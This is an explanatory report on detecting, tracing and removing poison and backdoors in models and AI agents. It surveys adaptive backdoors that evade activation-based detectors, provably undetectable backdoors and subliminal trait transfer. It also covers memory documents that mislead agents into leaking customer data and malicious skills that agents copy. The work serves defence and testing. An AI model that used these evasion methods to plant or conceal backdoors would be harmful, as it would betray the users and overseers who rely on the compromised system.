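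Backdoor detectors that use a model's activations often assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, designed a backdoor to violate this assumption. They trained a second network to tell poisoned images from clean ones by their activations, while training the main model to prevent this. On CIFAR-10, filtering with spectral signatures reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.5%, but their backdoor still succeeded 97.3% of the time. With activation clustering, the rates were 1.9% and 96.2%.

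That attacker controlled the training, as a dishonest model supplier would. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that planting data can be enough. They gave some images the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the model couldn't rely on the trigger alone. They also used weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than in the final attack. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, and the table shows how many of these four defences removed:

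| Defence | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE, a later version of spectral signatures that uses robust statistics, worked well against ordinary backdoors but poorly against adaptive ones, which were designed with it in mind. After SPECTRE had cleaned the data and the researchers had retrained the model, no ordinary backdoor worked more than 8% of the time, but the adaptive ones still worked 69% and 95% of the time.

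Stealth reduced the blended attack's success rate from 89% to 77% when no defence was used, and the rate fell further as Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled images. The attacks also became much easier to detect with about 1,000 mislabelled images. Even with 150, a classifier given the true labels, which a defender doesn't have, could find some difference between poisoned and clean activations.

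*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that this problem is unavoidable because every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. The company should therefore write down what each check assumes and test the check against attacks that violate that assumption.

### A test protocol

A useful test has to include attacks that the developers didn't design the detector around. The company can do this in several ways:

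- Before development starts, it sets aside whole families of attack and uses them only in the final test. New examples of a familiar attack are too easy.
- It gives an attacking team the detector's code, thresholds and a fixed budget of attempts, much as in the adaptive test of CAPTURE. An attack counts as a success only if the poison passes every check and still changes the system's behaviour.
- It spreads some attacks over months, sessions and accounts, as a boiling-frog attacker would, and measures the total effect at the end.
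- It runs the whole system on data without poison, including unusual but honest changes such as the new factory. A test on poisoned data alone would not have revealed how much *TraceGuard* removes from clean datasets.
- It reports the range of true error rates that fit each result.

The last point is easy to neglect when a detector has a perfect score. If a detector's true miss rate is p, its chance of catching all 100 attacks in a test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 3.0%. So after zero misses in 100 attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For n attacks without a miss, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. With five misses in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11%.

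The same rule applies to false alarms. The corpus example at the start needed a false-positive rate of 1 in 40,000 for half of the flags to be right. Showing that a detector meets this rate would take a test on about 120,000 clean documents with no false alarm.

These calculations assume the attacks are independent. If the 100 attacks were near-copies of five templates, the company would have closer to five results, and zero misses in five is consistent with a miss rate as high as 45%. The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Real attackers don't pick at random from the tester's list, so the adaptive team's result matters more than a narrow interval for familiar attacks.

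### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better testing can't catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest company training a classifier for a client can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can find. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

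One version works for any classifier but assumes that the client can only send inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, outputs the answer the attacker chose. Without the key, the client can't find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who can read the model's code might still notice the signature check.

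The stronger version hides the backdoor even from a client who has the weights and training data. It applies to two kinds of simple network that start from random weights. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure but replaces its random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. The proof for networks based on random Fourier features assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain lattice problems (problems about grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for networks with one layer of ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron) assumes that nobody can efficiently find a sparse pattern hidden in random data. These assumptions are unproven, but lattice problems also underlie encryption intended to withstand quantum computers.

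*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Ordinary pretrained models don't meet these conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports another weakness in the Fourier version. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

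Bogdanov and colleagues extend the proof to some deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker holds a secret vector that can be added to any input, changing the input substantially but the output very little. The total variation distance between honest and altered models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If n is 100 times m, that distance is 0.1 and, by the same argument as for CAPTURE, any detector's false-positive and miss rates would add up to at least 90%, even with unlimited computing power.

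For more practical networks, the evidence is experimental. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor in modern image classifiers that weight-based defences could not remove, but does not fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

### Does the proof apply to poisoned data?

All these attackers control more than the training examples. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would be detectable, since spectral methods can find it. Qi and colleagues later evaded those methods, but evading four defences is much weaker evidence of undetectability than a proof.

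Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a better reason why the cryptographic barrier may not apply. If the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

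Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

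But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a company that merely suspects a backdoor doesn't have. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing trigger-search method. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings that had to appear together, but with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor, and it doesn't cover poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised using the secret.

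Other replies try to make the backdoor harmless. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that if the functions a model can represent are efficiently learnable, a defender can efficiently recognise a triggered input when it arrives. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that for some tasks a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. If the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user can therefore choose r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither input on its own reveals x, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. This method requires a regularity in the correct answers that invoice approval probably lacks.

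A buyer could also ask for proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed. To guard against backdoors hidden in the random numbers used in training, the buyer would have to supply those numbers or check how the supplier generated them.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training data can also carry a trait that nobody can see in any example. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original design and repeats part of it. A "teacher" model is given a trait, such as a love of owls, through its instructions or through fine-tuning. It then produces unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. A "student" that starts from the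 same base model trains on what remains. A control student trains on similar material from a teacher without the trait. The student often shows the teacher's preference when asked neutral questions. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the material was code or written-out reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

In the repeat study, each student trained on 10,000 number sequences. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78% of the time after training on sequences from a teacher told to love him. The control did so 0.06% of the time. But the effect varied widely. Students named some animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, barely changed. Scoring the data would not have helped, since a classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary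 ones had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The original effect seems to require the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer between the Qwen and OLMo model families and found no transfer in either direction.

The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest when the LoRA matrices had an intermediate width and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also varied with the student's instructions. One student trained with Qwen's standard instructions named wolves 50% of the time when tested with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. The effect is therefore less dependable for an attacker, but testers can easily miss it if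 their instructions differ from those used in training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public, so it is too early to rule it out for every other method.

Two other studies suggest that the risk extends to ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model's preference passed to the student model through faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 to 19 percentage points, even when the text contradicted it.

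The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also works between different base models. A teacher model wrote short answers to general questions under instructions to favour a person, country or religion. The researchers removed every visible reference to the favoured subject and trained other models on the rest. Llama 3.1 then named Ronald Reagan in 74% of answers about its favourite and Qwen3 did so in 96%, compared with 0% after training on clean data. None of the 11 defences they tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. These included activation clustering, spectral signatures, paraphrasing every answer and a language-model judge given an exact description of how the attack worked.

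This may be a slightly different phenomenon. Some of the answers that the judge removed from a pro-British dataset contained British expressions such as "bin liners", so style could carry part of the signal. The attack is also demanding, because all the training data was poisoned in the main experiments. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, success depended on the share of poison rather than the number of poisoned examples, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A company could therefore probably weaken the attack by limiting how much of its training data comes from any one model, even if it can't recognise any poisoned examples.

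The company should also record which model generated each example and test that model for unwanted preferences. Testing the student model afterwards is less reliable, since audits of Draganov and colleagues' models only sometimes found the attack and did worse when the preference needed a password to activate it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method, STIFLE, that identifies and blocks subliminal traits without reducing performance on the intended task. Its tests used animal preferences, so it is unclear whether STIFLE would stop a harmful trait or an attacker who had studied it.

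## Investigating an alarm and confirming that the poison is gone

Some poison will get past every check, and the first sign of it may be a supplier asking why the company hasn't paid. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* gives the usual order of work after a security incident as root-cause analysis, traceback and cleanup. A system that learns needs more steps, because it keeps changing while people investigate it:

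1. Copy the memory, the model's parameters, the training data and the logs before anyone alters them. Some evidence disappears on its own, such as an adapter that lasts only one session.
2. Pause retraining and stop the assistant from writing to memory. If it has to keep working, it can use an older read-only memory while a person approves each payment.
3. Work out whether the fault lies in the memory, the model's weights or the data that produced those weights.
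4. Trace the harm to particular notes, examples or contributors.
5. Remove these, along with anything the system derived from them.
6. Repeat the tests that showed the harm, then restart learning gradually.

### Records that must already exist

Most of this is impossible if the company starts keeping records only after the alarm.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Each model version, with its training data and recipe | Comparing versions, and retraining without suspect examples |
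| The source of every example and note | Finding everything else from the same source |
| Dated snapshots of the memory | Finding when a note appeared, and going back |
| The request, retrieved notes, answer and tool calls for each task | Replaying the incident |
| Which notes each session read and wrote | Following copies of a bad note |
| Each contributor's updates, in federated learning | Finding a malicious contributor |

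The record of a note's source has to stay attached to the note. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES, a defence that kept its labels for untrusted documents only until the session ended. In the next session, the attack succeeded in all 101 cases where it could do harm. Storing the label with the document, and using it to strip out instructions on retrieval, blocked the attack in 98 of those cases.

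### Model or memory?

Ahad and colleagues study a mistake that investigators could easily make at the third step. Three agents prepare a company report using a shared store of documents. An attacker uploads a document that reads like company policy and leads the agents to include customer numbers that the report should leave out. The researchers argue that the company will blame the model, retrain it and leave the document in place. They call this the Misattribution Gap.

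They collected 64 failures caused by such documents and applied three existing methods for diagnosing agent failures:

| Method | Blamed the model | Blamed the memory | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Binary search | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

According to the abstract, "the attribution system" identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, but only binary search did so. The step-by-step method returned "memory_ambiguous" every time, which should prompt an investigator to check the memory. The methods were also used outside their original purpose, which was to identify which agent had made a mistake and when.

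It is unclear how often companies get stuck in a loop of useless retraining. Ahad and colleagues say this happened to 31 organisations, but these are the 31 companies in Microsoft's report, and those companies were planting the notes themselves.

The abstract also reports that four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints, but the detailed results show this for only two of them, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, at 508 checkpoints. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the final reports and 14% of the documents on upload. A company relying on AprielGuard or Granite Guardian would have had no warning, even though AprielGuard's training covered memory poisoning.

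### What the indistinguishability theorem assumes

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model can't settle the question. They argue that for any logs from a sound model with a poisoned memory, a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce identical logs. In the proof, they replace the planted document with harmless filler and assume that no field in the log distinguishes the two.

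But the log is defined to include the retrieved text, so one log would contain the false policy and the other would contain filler. An investigator who read that text and recognised the policy as false could tell the logs apart, and a company can check a suspicious policy against its official ones. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, so saved reasoning would also have been a useful lead.

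The theorem also does not cover experiments on the whole system. An investigator can run the same task with and without the document, which is how the researchers established the cause. With gpt-oss-20b as the agent, the violation rate was on average 69 percentage points higher with the document present. Five of the original 70 documents made no difference because the model broke the rule without them too, and in those cases the comparison correctly indicates that the memory was not the cause.

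The purchasing company can do the same by swapping one part at a time, if it has an older model and an older memory that it trusts:

| Current model, trusted memory | Trusted model, current memory | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Harmful | Memory |
| Harmful | Normal | Weights |
| Harmful | Harmful | Both, or something they share, such as a tool |
| Normal | Normal | A combination of the two, or the test missed the harm |

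The third row is quite plausible here, because answers based on a false note in March could become training data in April. If the fault is in the weights, the company can check the model file against its recorded hash. A mismatch suggests that someone replaced the file. If the hashes match, the more likely source is the training data or contributors' updates. A model scanner may also help, within the limits described earlier.

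### Finding the note responsible

To find the memory entry that caused the harm, Ahad and colleagues remove one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and rerun the task. They repeat each test three times and use the majority result. The first entry whose removal stops the harm is the likely cause.

This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attacks (a 25th didn't reproduce reliably). In the three missed attacks, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone. There were no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. These figures come from the sixth run of the experiment, after changes to the number of repeats and to one of the documents. Two of the earlier runs had a false alarm.

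This test needs far fewer runs with a retrieval log. Checking 10,000 documents with three runs each would take 30,000 runs. In the researchers' set-up, three agents each retrieve three documents, so the log would narrow the search to at most nine documents and 27 runs.

Like DriftGuard's one-note-at-a-time comparisons, this test fails if the memory contains two copies of the poison. An investigator could instead start from a trusted memory and add the suspect notes in groups. Any group that brings back the harm contains a copy, and the investigator can split that group further. This would still miss notes that cause harm only when combined with notes from another group.

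### Tracing a completion to its training files

Finding poisoned training examples by removing them one at a time would mean retraining the model after each removal. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool designed for code-completion models. It avoids this retraining by searching for examples that resemble the harmful completion, and it needs only the fine-tuning data and a report containing the prompt and that completion.

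In the first of its three stages, a language model summarises the unsafe behaviour as a "fingerprint", which includes the type of vulnerability, a general form of the code, likely disguises and the original snippet c. The next stage splits every training file d into functions d₁ to dₙ and scores the file by its best match:

H(c, d) = max cos(E(c), E(dᵢ))

where E turns code into an embedding. Using the maximum stops an attacker from hiding a bad function in a long file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files, and in the final stage a language model decides whether each one contains the same unsafe behaviour as the fingerprint.

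Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but their main tests searched only 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack). Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed 0% to 3% of the poisoned files. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the flagged files reduced the attacks' success rates from 17%–89% to at most 3%.

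CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files per case. That is under 0.1% of the 80,000 files, but the final stage checks only 500, and it wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files among those. With 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flags were wrong in every case. Deleting 72 extra files does little harm, but the flags are too unreliable to justify accusing a contributor.

Help Net Security raises a related doubt about the low false-positive rate. The three vulnerabilities, which include switching off certificate checks in web requests, are common in ordinary code, so the rate is informative only if the clean files include enough code of this kind. If thousands of unpoisoned files contained the same mistake, they could also push the poisoned ones out of the top 500. Gao and colleagues report that CodeTracer still worked with 8 million clean files, but the number of clean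 files matters less here than how many of them resemble the poisoned ones.

A file in which an honest programmer made the same mistake may also have helped teach the model the behaviour. CodeTracer finds similar code but doesn't measure what each file contributed, so it can't separate the attacker's files from those with accidental mistakes. It also assumes that the report is genuine. An attacker could invent a harmful completion to get honest programmers' files removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports first.

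### When the system has made its own copies

Finding the malicious code an attacker planted may not end the attack, because an agent may already have copied it. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that write small programs, called skills, and store them for later tasks. The researchers planted eight malicious skills among 232 harmless ones. The agents never ran the planted skills, but they used them as examples when writing new ones and copied the malicious code. The self-poisoning rate, which is the share of the 153 tasks on which an agent stored a new malicious skill, ranged from 20% to 42% across six language models.

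They then simulated a cleanup by deleting the planted skills after the initial round and running five more rounds, replacing half of the library in each. The rate returned to baseline immediately for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, fell slowly for GPT-OSS, held steady for Devstral, and rose slightly to 29% for Gemma 4. Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 68% in the fifth round, about the same as the 67% when the planted skills stayed in the library.

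Wu and colleagues explain this with a formula from the study of epidemics. Each malicious skill produces on average

ρ = c × q × φ

new ones per round, where q is how often agents retrieve it, c is the chance that they copy it when they do, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. The infection can sustain itself if ρ is above 1. If c and φ are both 0.5, agents would have to retrieve each malicious skill more than four times a round. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose skills that kept appearing in unrelated tasks, while DeepSeek's were so specific that later tasks stopped retrieving them. The formula wrongly predicted that the infection would persist in DeepSeek, though, so a value below 1 shouldn't reassure an investigator much.

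The set-up encouraged copying, since the agents had to write a new skill for every task and could read old skills but not run them. Copying may be less common in ordinary use, but the problem for cleanup would be the same, because the copies have new names. A list of all the planted names matched none of 275 malicious copies. A code scanner found 85% of them, but only 7% after a one-line change to the malicious code.

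Following the records is more dependable than searching for names. The investigator lists every session that read the original, treats everything those sessions wrote as suspect, and repeats the process for each suspect item. MemoryDojo found similar descendants in ordinary agent memories. But the list can grow quickly. If five sessions read each suspect note and each saves two notes, there will be 10 suspects after one generation and 1,110 in total after three. Wu and colleagues suggest blocking agents from retrieving agent-written skills until a curator has signed them. This would stop copies from spreading, but the agent would learn more slowly and the curator would have to recognise malicious code.

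### Repair, rollback or retraining

The company can now repair the memory, go back to an earlier snapshot or retrain the model, and it may need to do more than one of these.

| Remedy | What the company loses | What may remain | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory repair | Honest notes removed or weakened by mistake | Copies, and notes nobody suspected | The harm stops, and returns in a test copy when the suspect notes go back in |
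| Rollback | Everything learned since the snapshot | Older poison, and poison in parts not rolled back | The snapshot predates every suspect item and passes tests that the current system fails |
| Retraining | Time, computing power and the removed examples | Poison the trace missed, and anything in memory | The new model passes with a trusted memory, while one retrained on the full data fails |

Repair doesn't have to mean deletion. In Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, a system called DREAM gives each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the entry's retrieval score by it. Suspicious entries fade according to

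w′ = w × exp(−λ), where λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − u)

Here, s is the level of suspicion, u is how useful the entry has been, and λ₀ and k are constants. A wrongly suspected entry can recover, which is an advantage over deletion. Liu and colleagues report that DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks on a medical-records agent by over 95%.

DREAM may work less well on a false account number. If the assistant had used the number in several apparently successful payments, u could be close to 1 and the note would barely fade. DREAM measures suspicion by adding random noise to each entry's embedding. Two of the three parts of its score depend only on how similar the noisy version is to the original. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so if all embeddings have the same length, this similarity differs between entries only by chance. The remaining part would then mostly flag entries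 close to the average of the whole memory, and there is no particular reason to expect a note with a false account number to be among them.

Rollback is simpler, but the right snapshot is the last one before the poison arrived, which may be long before the alarm. Suppose a company takes a snapshot on the first of each month, the false note arrived on 3 March and the alarm came on 20 June. The company would have to return to the 1 March snapshot and lose 111 days of notes, though it could restore some of them after tracing their sources. It would also have to replace any model trained since 3 March, because restoring the memory doesn't change the weights. Neither Ahad and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested rollback, so the case for it depends on this reasoning and on the quality of the snapshots.

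Retraining should start from a model that predates the poison, because further training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place. Tracing also has to identify nearly all of the poison, since the small share that *TraceGuard* missed in one attack was enough to keep that attack working.

### Testing again

The company should run its final tests on the preserved, poisoned copy as well as on the repaired system. If the poisoned copy passes, the tests can't detect the harm, so a pass by the repaired system doesn't show that the poison is gone.

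The number of tests needed depends on how rare the remaining harm could be. If the original note affected 21% of tasks, 13 clean results in a row would rule out that rate with 95% confidence. But 13 tests could easily miss a surviving copy that affects 1% of tasks, and ruling that out would take about 300. The tests should include reworded requests and other suppliers, because a copy may affect different tasks than the original did.

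A single round of testing would also miss poison whose effects return over time. The company should let a test copy of the repaired system read and write memory over many sessions, as in the EVOMAL experiment, and check whether the harm rises. If it doesn't, the company can turn learning back on in the real system one part at a time, starting with memory and retraining only after people have checked the new notes.
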